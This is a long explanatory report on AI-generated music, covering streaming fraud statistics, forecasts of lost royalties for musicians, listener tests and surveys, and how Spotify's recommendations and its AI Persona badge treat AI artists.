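A newer model would have saved Smith very little. At half a cent a stream, a Lyria song that costs $0.08 pays for itself after 16 fake plays. Running thousands of accounts without a streaming service noticing is harder, and Lyria doesn't help with that. Smith also had all the songs he needed in 2023, long before Lyria 3 came out.

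In 2025, Deezer classified up to 85% of plays on fully AI-generated tracks as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Most of the fake plays, however, must have been of recordings that Deezer hadn't identified as fully AI-generated. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for less than a third of the fraud. In November 2025, when AI tracks had only about 0.5% of streams, they would have accounted for about a twentieth.

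Deezer also says that fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading AI tracks, but this doesn't follow from the percentage of plays that are fraudulent. Most AI tracks on Deezer never get a play, and one person with a network of bots can produce more streams than thousands of hobbyists. Fraudsters may well upload most of the tracks too, but showing that would require figures on uploaders.

When Deezer catches a fake play, it removes it from the royalty calculation, so other musicians lose nothing. The 85% therefore mostly measures attempted theft. Musicians' actual losses depend on the fake plays that services miss and so can't count. Venable warns that indicators of fraud can be wrong, in which case a service might withhold money from a musician with real listeners.

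### Production music and commissions

An AI song can cost musicians money even if nobody streams it, such as when a company generates the music for an advert instead of paying a musician for it.

Companies such as Epidemic Sound license production music by the track or by subscription. Customers can also commission a composer to write new music. In both cases, the composer may also earn royalties if a broadcaster uses the music. Music Business Worldwide noted that Google aimed Lyria 3 Pro at much the same customers, from podcasters to game studios.

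The price difference can be enormous or trivial, depending on what the customer was buying before. Consider a YouTuber who needs four pieces of music a month, and suppose that a library subscription costs $15 a month and a composer charges $500 per piece. (Actual prices vary widely, and these are only round numbers for comparison.)

| Source of four pieces of music | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Lyria 3 Pro, at Google's price for developers | $0.32 |
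| Library subscription | $15 |
| Commissions from a composer | $2,000 |

Switching from the music library to Lyria saves less than $15 a month. A professional YouTuber might not switch, since a library subscriber can listen to finished tracks and choose one, while a Lyria user has to write prompts without knowing how the song will turn out. Replacing the composer with Lyria saves nearly $2,000, but people who pay that much often want to ask for changes, and developers can't edit a Lyria song once the model has generated it. A company that wants exclusive use of its jingle has another reason to hire a composer, because American law generally gives no copyright to music made entirely by AI.

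Lyria therefore seems most likely to replace cheap commissions, such as a theme for a small podcast or a tune for a local advert, and licences sold one track at a time. It may also be used by people who would never have paid for music. A teacher who adds a generated tune to a classroom video hasn't taken a job from a composer if the video would otherwise have had no music.

People who cared only about price could already use free background music instead of paying a musician. PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024) notes that Meta has offered creators a free library of its own audio clips since 2017. Lyria's advantage over a free library is that it can fit the music to a particular video.

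The market is fairly small. Arizton's *Is AI Rewriting the Rules of the Stock Music Market?* (2026) valued stock music, a close equivalent of production music, at $1.45 billion worldwide in 2024 and predicted that it would reach $2.40 billion by 2030. Arizton sells market research reports, so its estimate isn't strong evidence. Even if the market grows as predicted, the extra revenue could go to AI companies or the libraries rather than to composers.

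Neither Epidemic Sound nor composers' organisations appear to have responded publicly to Lyria 3 Pro. Music Business Worldwide's article warning Epidemic Sound about the model included no comment from the company. The closest thing to a response came in 2024, before the launch, when someone at a collecting society told PMP Strategy that generative AI could significantly affect background music, particularly where customers need a lot of it quickly.

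### The forecast of a 24% loss

The claim about a quarter of musicians' income comes from CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). CISAC is the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. PMP Strategy, a consulting firm CISAC hired, estimated that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk in 2028. The amount at risk would be €4 billion that year and €10 billion over five years.

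PMP's method had four steps:

1. Divide the royalties that collecting societies bring in by source, such as digital services or television.
2. Project each source to 2028 from past trends, as if generative AI didn't exist.
3. Estimate the percentage of each source that fully AI-generated music would take.
4. Apply those percentages to the projections and add up the losses.

The result depends mainly on the third step. PMP set the percentages through interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts. It interviewed about 50 people between July and September 2024 for the whole study, which also covered film and television.

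| Source of songwriters' royalties | Estimated loss to AI in 2028 | Where PMP expected AI music to be used |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 30% | Social media, streamed video, mood playlists, games |
| Television and radio | 22% | Background music, mainly in cheaper productions |
| Live and background | 22% | Shops, malls and restaurants |
| CD and video | 21% | Video games |

The interviewees presumably knew the business well, but many represented organisations whose members stood to lose money. CISAC also helped validate the assumptions and used the results to call for government action. The percentages could still be right, but they are informed opinions about a change that had barely begun, and nobody could have checked them against data at the time.

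PMP was predicting slower growth in creators' income, not a drop of a quarter from current levels. It compared 2028 with a hypothetical 2028 without AI, in which creators would collect about €16 billion. Subtracting the €4 billion "at risk" leaves about €12 billion, which is still more than the roughly €10 billion in PMP's chart for 2023.

In other ways the forecast may be too low. Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* pointed out that "music creators" here means songwriters, so recording artists' losses would be extra. PMP's music estimate also counted only money that passes through collecting societies. A composer's fee for an advert's soundtrack usually goes straight to the composer, so the €4 billion leaves out much of the income from commissioned work that Lyria might replace.

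Music Week's *Generative AI could hit music creators to the tune of €10 billion* noted that the forecast also assumes regulation will stay the same, so it excludes any new laws that would make AI companies pay musicians. Licensing deals could also offset part of the loss, and several music companies have signed them since.

### What has happened since the forecast

PMP expected fully AI-generated music to bring in about 20% of traditional streaming services' revenue by 2028, and about 60% of music libraries' revenue. In the worked example, a 20% share would cut the payment for a million human streams from €10,204 to €8,163. PMP expected most of AI music's streaming revenue to replace money that human works would have earned, and only a small part to come from new kinds of service.

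So far, the streaming forecast looks much too high. PMP's chart appears to put AI's share of streaming revenue at about 5% in 2025. On Deezer, AI tracks made up about 0.5% of streams in November 2025 and have stayed between 1% and 3% since January 2026, even though daily AI uploads grew by half. To reach 20% by 2028, the share would have to grow at least sixfold from Deezer's highest figure, and by even more if fake plays are excluded.

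This could happen if AI songs got much better or if services began to promote them. PMP thought streaming companies might generate their own tracks for mood playlists to save on royalties. Deezer, by contrast, has kept AI tracks out of its recommendations, so a company with a different policy might see a different result.

PMP attributed about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion loss in 2028 to music streaming, so a mistaken streaming forecast would affect less than a quarter of the total. The rest would come from sources such as television, social media and music in shops. Deezer nevertheless cites the study in its press releases about AI uploads, where it calls the threatened loss a "colossal, even critical, challenge". In the same release from July, Deezer also said the effect on its own service is minimal. Both claims could be true, because they mostly concern different income.

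The forecast for music libraries is the part of the prediction most relevant to Google's pitch, but it has the least evidence for or against it. There is no good way to check it yet, because there seems to be no public count of how many adverts, videos or shops use generated music, or of how many of them would otherwise have paid for a licence.

### Similar forecasts from Australia and Europe

APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, reached a figure close to CISAC's. Its report *AI and Music* estimated that AI would put 23% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with total damage of AUD 519 million.

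The AUD 519 million is a total over five years. As a rough illustration, if the annual loss grew in equal steps, it would be about AUD 35 million in the first year and AUD 173 million in the fifth. APRA AMCOS may not assume such a steady increase.

The consulting firm Goldmedia produced the report. Its summary of key facts, *AI and Music*, describes a survey of more than 4,200 APRA AMCOS members, a third of whom regularly used AI in their work. CIAM's *APRA AMCOS AI and Music Report* adds that the research included economic projections and interviews with academics and people in the industry. Like the PRS survey in Britain, the survey is useful for learning how musicians use AI and what they fear. It can't show how much income they will lose in 2028, so that number has to come from the projections.

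Another study, which GEMA (2024) published with the French collecting society SACEM, estimated that about €950 million in royalties would be at risk in Germany and France in 2028 if creators got no share of AI companies' revenue.

The studies' similar results, especially the 23% and 24%, are better understood as related estimates than as independent confirmation of one another. Collecting societies paid for all three studies, the forecasts date from the same year, and Goldmedia's sources included a CISAC report on royalties.

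### Studies that measure displacement

Economists have begun to look for losses that have already happened, and the clearest evidence comes from illustration. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post their work. After AI image generation arrived, illustrations received fewer bookmarks, which the researchers used to measure viewers' attention.

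Kim and colleagues also found that artists who drew the franchises with the largest influx of AI images reduced their uploads more than other artists did. This comparison helps separate AI's effect from a general decline in the site's popularity, which would probably have affected artists across the site. The more exposed artists also began to avoid tags common on AI images and to draw a wider range of franchises, which the researchers interpreted as a way of spreading the risk.

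Something similar could happen in music, most likely in genres where AI tracks are common and listeners don't care who the artist is. There's no sign of it in Deezer's upload figures. The number of tracks Deezer didn't identify as fully AI-generated held steady while AI uploads multiplied. AI-assisted songs in that group could be hiding a decline in wholly human music, and musicians might keep releasing songs while earning less from them. Still, if AI were driving large numbers of musicians to give up, the number of these tracks would probably have fallen.

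The two cases may differ in how people find the work. An AI picture on Pixiv can appear beside a human one under the same tag, while Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. People also return to a favourite song far more often than to most pictures, which protects musicians who already have an audience.

Research on artists' jobs has found less harm. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) concluded that the American evidence was more consistent with an early change in artists' tasks than with an immediate loss of work or pay, but did not rule out larger effects as more people adopt AI.

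*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with. It then uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in outcomes between more and less exposed occupations over the same period. The data come from payroll records, household surveys, which are better at capturing freelance income, and surveys that asked workers directly about AI.

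The freelance data are important because many musicians are self-employed. But the ranking fits this question poorly because it covers exposure to language models, which can write lyrics or a grant application, while Lyria produces the recording itself. A composer of background music might therefore rank as only moderately exposed while facing direct competition from a music generation model. The study came out before Lyria 3, so it can't measure that model's effects.

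### Whether paying musicians would reduce the loss

Many proposed remedies would make AI companies pay for the music they train on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, suggests that this could protect musicians' income without protecting demand for their music.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a market in which creators receive a share of the revenue from AI-generated content. They can earn money as suppliers of training data even after customers stop buying their own work. As AI improves, it displaces more of their sales, but they are better off because their share of its revenue grows. Presumably they also have less reason to compete with a product that pays them. The overall economy gains in the model, but consumers lose.

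The result depends partly on how hard the AI is to use. Customers may go back to human creators if it takes a lot of effort to prompt the AI into producing what they want, but moderate effort doesn't stop the displacement. Google has been reducing that effort, most recently with Lyria 3.5's genre menu and templates, which by this reasoning would favour the AI.

Musicians' income also depends on how licensing money is divided. If every creator gets an equal share, those who have lost their customers can stay in business as data suppliers, even if they contribute little to the AI's quality. If payments depend on contribution, creators with higher-quality work get more, and an obscure composer could be left with neither commissions nor much compensation.

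The paper doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be in music. It does show why licences may not solve the problem CISAC forecasts, since a composer might recover some of the lost income through payments for training but still lose work.

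## Can listeners tell AI songs from human ones, and do they want them?

In most tests, listeners do little better than guessing when asked whether an unlabeled song is AI-made, and sometimes they do worse. In surveys, more people say that AI puts them off a song than say it attracts them. Both can be true because many listeners care about who made a song as well as how it sounds.

### What Deezer's 97% means

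The most quoted figure comes from Deezer, which announced in a press release on 12 November 2025 that 97% of participants in a survey it commissioned from Ipsos "couldn't tell the difference" between AI and human music. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online between 6 and 10 October in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and had to decide which were fully AI-generated.

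The release doesn't explain how Ipsos marked the test. O'Brien reported in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks failed. The 97% is therefore the share of people who didn't get a perfect score. The News International wrote that listeners failed "in 97% of tests", which is right only if a "test" means one person's whole set of three. Most readers would probably take the phrase to mean that people misjudged 97 songs out of 100.

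To pass Deezer's test, participants had to judge all three tracks correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that one time in eight, so 87.5% of guessers would fail, even though they would be right about half the songs on average. The real participants did worse, with only 3% passing.

That still doesn't show how accurate they were per song. Average accuracy could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got no tracks right, to about 68%, if they all got two right. One misleading track could also account for most of the failures. For example, if 75% of people judged each of two tracks correctly but only 5% judged the third correctly, and the answers were independent, fewer than 3% would get a perfect score even though about 52% of answers would be correct.

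O'Brien played Deezer's three tracks to ten people. Their guesses were right 43% of the time, and one person got all three. Several thought one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real. Ten people is a tiny sample, but their answers show that a wrong guess doesn't always mean the song sounded human.

The music was also limited in range. All three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

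### How often people are right about a song

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test. It analyses answers from 308 people, who each heard four pairs of songs. Each pair had one Suno song that a user had shared on Reddit and one independent musician's song from a collection compiled in 2019, before Suno existed.

When people tried to pick the AI song from a randomly matched pair, they were right 53% of the time, which is statistically no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar in style, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. Presumably a strange voice is easier to notice when there are fewer other differences between the songs. People whose comments mentioned vocals, sound or technical quality also tended to do better, as did those who had played an instrument for more than ten years.

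These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which participants said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers count as wrong, people identified the AI song only 34% of the time.

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) used far fewer pieces. In September 2024, about 50 people heard two pairs of unlabelled instrumentals, one calm and one upbeat, each with a Suno piece and a human one. They did slightly better than chance on the upbeat pair but very badly on the calm pair, where most took the human piece for AI and the Suno piece for human. That result reflects the two particular recordings more than AI music in general, and it shows how one track could have lowered Deezer's pass rate.

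James O'Donnell of *MIT Technology Review* also made an informal quiz covering 12 genres for the magazine's newsroom. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) reports an average score of 46%.

| Test | AI music | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues, random pairs | Suno songs from Reddit | 53% of those that picked one song |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, similar pairs | Suno songs from Reddit | 66% of those that picked one song |
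| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, calm pair | One Suno instrumental | 14% |
| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, upbeat pair | One Suno instrumental | 57% |
| O'Donnell's quiz | Samples in 12 genres | 46% |

Musical training doesn't guarantee success either. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodic excerpts to 71 people with musical training and found only a very small link between an excerpt's actual source and the source listeners guessed, though a short melody gives even an expert few clues.

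None of these experiments used Lyria 3, and the Reddit songs date from February 2025 or earlier. How human a song sounds depends considerably on the model that made it. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) asked listeners to rate tracks from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Tracks from Suno 3.5 averaged 3.64, and those from Stable Audio 2.0 averaged 2.88. Songs from newer models are presumably harder to spot than either.

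### What people say they want

Luminate, an entertainment data company, asks Americans whether the use of generative AI makes them more or less interested in music. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public put net interest at −13% in May 2025 and −20% in November. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 44% were less interested in the later survey and 24% were more interested. The remaining 32% matches NPR's statement that about a third were indifferent. Luminate dates the later survey to September, but the decline is the same.

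The answers for film and television were almost identical, at 43% and 24%. This suggests that people were mostly judging the use of AI in entertainment, not how AI songs sound. The music question also covered songs made only partly with AI, although people were more negative about fully generated ones.

Interest fell most noticeably among the youngest listeners. Luminate didn't ask why, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suggested that musicians' campaigns against AI, worries about jobs and general fatigue with AI could all have contributed. People were especially negative about new AI songs in the style of an existing artist.

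Two later reports on young people could both be true, though they seem to conflict. MAX, a music company, announced in March 2026 that 35% of Gen Z respondents would stop liking a song they enjoyed if they found out AI had made it. *Majority of Gen Z and millennials are listening to AI music* (Marshall, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley survey in which most young adults said they listened to AI music. The 35% is a minority, and plenty of people listen to things they have doubts about.

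Surveys of how much AI music people hear are also less reliable because people often can't recognise it. In the 2025 Deezer survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended a fully AI-generated song to them, and another 25% weren't sure. The 58% may have been right, but most would have had no reliable way to know.

People's statements about what they would do are not very firm either. Among the streaming users in Deezer's survey, 66% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. Those figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% said both. The 45% who wanted a filter to remove AI music overlap with these groups to an unknown extent. Support was strongest for clear labels, which 80% of all respondents wanted.

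### What happens when a song has a label

A listener can enjoy an AI song without recognizing it as one, then lose interest on learning that no one sang it. Researchers can test this by playing the same recording to different people and changing only what they say about its origin.

Stammer and colleagues tested how 178 people responded to 76 AI tracks. They told one group that the music was by AI and another that it came from film soundtracks. A third group had to guess whether each track was AI or human. On a five-point scale, average liking was 3.18 for the "soundtracks", 2.88 for the tracks labelled as AI and 2.87 when people had to guess. Suspecting that a track was by AI therefore seems to have lowered ratings as much as being told it was, though the word "soundtrack" may also have made the music seem more professional.

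Once the researchers accounted for people's attitudes to AI and other characteristics, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes largely explained the gap. This is plausible, but the margin of error ran from about zero to 0.43, so the label may also have had a separate effect. The choice of model mattered more than the label. Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

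Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found a larger effect, at least for one piece of music. They gave some participants correct labels, gave others swapped labels and left the rest to guess, then asked everyone which piece in each pair they preferred.

| Labels | Preferred the AI piece (calm pair) | Preferred the AI piece (upbeat pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41% | 37% |
| None | 69% | 39% |
| Swapped, so the AI piece appeared as human | 72% | 50% |

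The calm Suno piece was the favourite until people knew it was AI-generated. Of the 34 people who preferred it without a label, 32 thought a human had composed it. Even participants who strongly opposed AI in music chose AI pieces two-thirds of the time, most likely because they also thought humans had composed them.

Listeners also judged which piece was better at creating the intended mood. More people chose the human music in all three groups, and the labels made no significant difference. Ray Chaudhuri works for Myndstream, the wellness music company that composed the human pieces, so it would be good for another team to repeat the study with more music.

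Labels can also affect whether listeners imagine a story as they hear music. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked 300 people whether they had done so while listening to short instrumental pieces. They said they had for 57% of the pieces labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the music made no significant difference.

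Other researchers have found no penalty for songs described as AI-made. In *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026), 400 British and American participants listened to songs with Norwegian lyrics after reading that either a human musician or an AI model had created them. The two groups responded about equally. People did rate songs lower after reading that the creator had behaved immorally, so they were paying attention to the descriptions. The experiment could have missed a small effect of AI, but a large one is unlikely in these conditions.

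*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and found similarly mixed results. In one set of experiments, an AI label made people like classical music less but had little or no effect for some electronic music, where people may already expect machines. In another experiment, 64 people heard AI pop songs randomly labelled as human or AI. They didn't generally prefer the songs labelled as human, and those labelled as AI scored higher for positive emotion.

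The review also covers an experiment in which participants' initial resistance to AI music weakened after they heard it, although some remained reluctant to endorse it. Surveys that ask about AI music in general may therefore overstate how many people would reject a particular song. Blind tests may understate it, because they leave out information that many listeners say they want.

### AI acts with real audiences

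Some openly AI acts have found an audience. Xania Monet and Breaking Rust have reached Billboard charts, and Monet signed a multimillion-dollar record deal with Hallwood Media, Michigan Public reported. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reported that AI projects were among the most-streamed artists on Spotify. The Velvet Sundown, an AI band, passed a million monthly listeners there.

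These audiences are consistent with Luminate's survey. A song can succeed without majority approval, and if 24% of Americans are more interested in music made with AI, that is tens of millions of potential listeners. Monthly listener counts also include people who heard a song once in a playlist and never looked up who made it.

Monet is a better example of people choosing AI music, but her songs involve more human writing than a one-line prompt to Gemini. Telisha Jones, the Mississippi poet behind the character, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs. Fans may feel a connection to Jones's writing even though they know the voice is synthetic. Powell thought generated songs lacked that connection when he predicted that few people would willingly listen to much AI music.

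His prediction depends on whether people come back to these songs and grow attached to them. The experiments can't settle that, since most of them measured reactions to short excerpts. He and Sun found little evidence about how people respond to AI music over longer periods.

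## Why did Spotify recommend AI songs, and what has it changed?

Spotify bases its recommendations largely on what people play and which songs they put together in playlists, and an AI song can do well on both. Until 2026, the company had no rule against recommending artists who don't exist. It now leaves them out by default, but it identifies them by their pictures and other parts of their public identity, not by their music, so the rule doesn't cover a real person who uploads unedited Lyria songs.

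### The complaint

TechRadar's *AI music is flooding Spotify, and subscribers are furious* collected complaints from Reddit before Spotify had any labels for AI artists. Subscribers were finding AI songs in Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist that Spotify updates every Monday, and in Release Radar, its equivalent for new releases. Many wanted to filter these songs out. Some believed that Spotify was promoting AI music so it could pay real artists less.

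The article's writer, Rowan Davies, had never found an AI song in his recommendations. He thought this was partly because he chose so much of his music himself. Reddit threads are a poor guide to how common the problem was, since people with normal recommendations have little reason to post about them.

Bloomberg Opinion columnist Dave Lee (2026), in *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, called it a "deeply violating experience" to find that an algorithm had put an AI song in a playlist. Lee regards fully AI-generated music as an abomination, so would presumably have objected however good the song was.

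The best-known case is The Velvet Sundown, a supposed four-man band that released two albums of generic psychedelic rock in quick succession in summer 2025. According to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay*, the songs appeared in Discover Weekly and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, and had millions of streams within a few weeks. Someone claiming to be a member discussed the band's use of AI with journalists, then admitted lying about being involved. The band later acknowledged on its official profile that AI had composed and sung everything.

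*The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, contrasted the band's nearly one million listeners in a few weeks with the six months to a year, or longer, that human artists often need to see results on Spotify. That compares an exceptional AI act with ordinary human ones. News coverage also sent curious people to the band's profile. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told NPR that plays of such acts jump when the media notice them and soon fall again. So it's unclear how much of the audience came from Spotify's recommendations.

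### How an unknown AI song gets recommended

Spotify lists the main inputs to its recommendations on a public page, last updated in March 2026. The most important, according to the page, is a listener's "taste profile", which is based on actions such as searching, playing, skipping and saving. Other inputs include the behaviour of other users and features of the song, such as its genre and release date. The page doesn't mention whether a human made the music.

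According to *Link Me Baby One More Time* (2024), a study of music discovery on Spotify, the company ran an algorithm called word2vec on users' playlists every day. Researchers developed word2vec for language, where it gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Spotify treated each playlist as a document and each track as a word, so tracks that often shared playlists got similar vectors, each with 80 numbers.

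*Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a system that also computes 80 numbers from the audio of each track. It then summarises a listener by combining the vectors of the tracks that person has played. Spotify may have changed these systems since, but a recommender of this kind could promote an AI song as follows:

1. The uploader, or someone else, adds the song to playlists of psychedelic rock.
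2. The algorithm gives the song a vector close to those of the human recordings in the same playlists.
3. A fan of those recordings has a similar vector, because the system calculated it from them.
4. The system compares the two vectors, finds a close match and suggests the song.
5. If the fan saves the song or plays it to the end, the system has more reason to suggest it to similar people. If most people skip it, the system has less.

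Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 80, and the fan's vector was (0.9, 0.2), the AI song's was (0.8, 0.3) and a human folk song's was (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The AI song scores 0.99 and the folk song scores 0.32, so the fan is recommended the AI song.

A model can learn to group songs by style surprisingly well from listening data, without any description of the music. *Project Qualia* (2026) trained a similar model on 531.6 million plays from the music-tracking site Last.fm, then subtracted each artist's average vector to check that the model wasn't just grouping songs by the same artist. Thousands of pairs of songs by different artists still had very similar vectors, and these songs formed recognisable clusters such as trip-hop and 1990s grunge.

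Recommenders based only on listening have nothing to learn from when nobody has played a song yet. *MusicRec* (2026) notes that they get much worse in this situation, which is why researchers add information from audio and lyrics. That information might even favour AI songs. Powell complained that Lyria's songs are typical of their genre, which would make them easy to match with other songs in it.

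Spotify also recommends unfamiliar artists on purpose. In an interview on its own site, it described personalisation as giving people what they like while "pushing you a bit outside your comfort zone". An unknown name in Discover Weekly therefore does not mean that something has gone wrong.

Spotify hasn't published the sequence of events that got The Velvet Sundown into Discover Weekly, so any explanation is inference. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that recommenders tend to favour artists who are already popular and overlook new ones. The band therefore probably needed an early source of plays. The large playlists could have provided both those plays and the shared playlist entries that the algorithm uses. Bot plays could have a similar effect if Spotify failed to filter them out. But the Discover Weekly recommendations may have come first.

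### Was Spotify promoting AI songs to save money?

The subscribers' suspicion has some basis. Spotify acknowledges on its recommendations page that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence what it recommends. It gives the example of Discovery Mode, in which an artist or label chooses a song to prioritise. Spotify becomes more likely to recommend the song and takes a commission on the resulting streams.

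Michigan Public also quoted the journalist Liz Pelly, whose reporting found that Spotify had filled out playlists with background music that production companies made in bulk. Pelly thought services should tell listeners when they recommend a track because a deal lets them pay a lower royalty. Spotify replied that it prioritises listener satisfaction, that people want mood music, and that this music is a very small part of its catalogue.

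However, replacing a human song with an AI song doesn't normally save Spotify money. Under pro-rata payment, the AI song takes the same amount from the royalty pool as the human one would have. Spotify would benefit only if the AI song's owner had accepted worse terms, and there's no public evidence of such a deal for the AI songs in Discover Weekly. An ordinary recommender with no rule against AI songs is enough to explain why they were there.

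Spotify had chosen not to have such a rule. In 2025 it told NPR that it "doesn't police the tools artists use". The Velvet Sundown wasn't imitating a real band, so its profile could stay up.

### Spotify's measures before the AI Persona badge

In September 2025, Spotify announced that its new spam filter would tag offending uploaders and tracks and stop recommending them. It also promised not to rank songs lower because their makers had disclosed using AI, and said it treated all music equally, "regardless of the tools used to make it". Its main measures in 2026 largely followed that principle, because they dealt with who the artist was and left disclosure of tools voluntary.

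**Artist Profile Protection** came first, on 24 March 2026, the day before Google released Lyria 3 Pro. Spotify said easily made AI tracks had worsened the problem of songs appearing under the wrong artist's name, as Music Business Worldwide's *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases* reported. If an impostor gets a song onto a real artist's profile, Spotify can also recommend it to that artist's listeners.

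Artists who turn the feature on can approve or decline releases that name them. If they do neither, Spotify won't list them as the artist. They can also give trusted distributors a private key that approves releases automatically. During the beta test, Spotify applied the check to most but not all distributors.

This feature could have kept the fake song off Ormella's profile, but it wouldn't have helped Benedict Cork, because his imitator released the song under a different name. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Spotify planned to offer the feature to all artists by the end of the year.

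**AI Credits** let artists disclose which parts of a song they made with AI, such as the lyrics, vocals or instruments. The beta test began on 16 April, according to Gadget Hacks. The artist's distributor submits the information, and listeners can find it in the song's details.

By August, Spotify was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. This total isn't comparable to Deezer's count of AI tracks, though the figures look similar, because it includes songs made only partly with AI and one song may have several credits. Spammers also have little reason to volunteer that they used AI.

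**Verified by Spotify**, launched on 30 April, gives a green check mark to artists who meet Spotify's standards. Its reviewers look for sustained listener interest, compliance with the rules, and signs of a real artist, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists or AI personas aren't eligible.

Spotify said the check mark would cover more than 99% of the artists people actively search for. About 300,000 artists had it by October, according to *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026). But many human musicians don't have one, especially if they are new, so lacking one is only weak evidence that an artist isn't real. Spotify also gave low priority to people who make background music, who probably have the most to fear from Lyria.

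### The AI Persona badge

Spotify announced its most important change to recommendations on 11 August. From mid-September, it would label artists whose public identity appeared to be AI-generated and would not recommend their music by default. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* linked the policy to the controversy over The Velvet Sundown and to surveys showing that listeners were losing interest in AI music.

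The badge reads "AI Persona" when artists disclose their status themselves and "Likely AI Persona" when Spotify's reviewers make the decision. Artists can appeal against the second version, but Spotify has the final say, and the badge stays if the artist does nothing. The reviewers started with artists whose audiences exceeded thresholds that Spotify hasn't published. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) reported that reviewers and artists had labelled thousands of profiles by 20 October.

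A badged artist can stay on Spotify, and listeners can search for and play the songs. Spotify may recommend more to people who show deliberate interest, for example by following the artist. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* points out the practical difficulty that people now have to find such an artist before Spotify will recommend the artist to them.

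The exclusion covers Spotify's own editorial and algorithmic recommendations. Users can apparently still add the songs to their playlists, and large user-made playlists were one way The Velvet Sundown reached people. Followers of those playlists should at least see the badge beside the artist's name.

### Which artists does the badge reach?

Spotify's definition of an AI Persona covers any artist who appears to the public as a photorealistic person made with AI.

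A photorealistic invented singer is the case Spotify had in mind. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) recalled that the Velvet Sundown's creators distributed AI-generated photos of musicians who didn't exist. Sienna Rose, whom *Dream machine* (2026) describes as an AI artist with millions of Spotify streams in late 2025, would also qualify if her pictures meet the definition. A similar singer with only a few hundred listeners might escape review for some time.

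Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*, a help page for listeners, says that a badged artist's music may be fully human-made, fully AI-generated or a mixture. A songwriter who invents a singer and uses an AI-generated portrait could therefore lose recommendations even if humans wrote and performed every song.

Spotify's AI persona badge doesn't apply to cartoon avatars or other characters that aren't photorealistic, according to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), a guest article based on Spotify's help pages. Someone could generate an entire catalogue with Lyria, use a drawing of a fox as the artist and avoid the badge. Spotify might still refuse to verify that artist, but it hasn't said that it withholds recommendations from unverified artists.

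This also suggests that people could easily get around the rule by replacing a photorealistic portrait with a drawing. Spotify may review a profile again when its picture or name changes, so switching to a drawing might even get an existing badge removed.

A real person who uploads unedited Lyria songs under their own name, with a genuine photo, isn't an AI Persona. Neither is a real person who does so under a stage name. Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* suggested that this may be unequal treatment, because known musicians who use AI are unlikely to get the badge. It gave Paul McCartney and Randy Travis as examples, although McCartney's best-known use of AI was to restore a John Lennon demo, which is very different from generating a song.

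Spotify may still stop recommending the Lyria songs if it identifies them as slop or spam. In October it announced that it had removed more than 50 million such tracks from recommendations. It identified them using listeners' reactions, upload patterns, information about the tracks and the results of several companies' AI-music detectors. The audio can therefore affect recommendations, even though it doesn't affect the badge.

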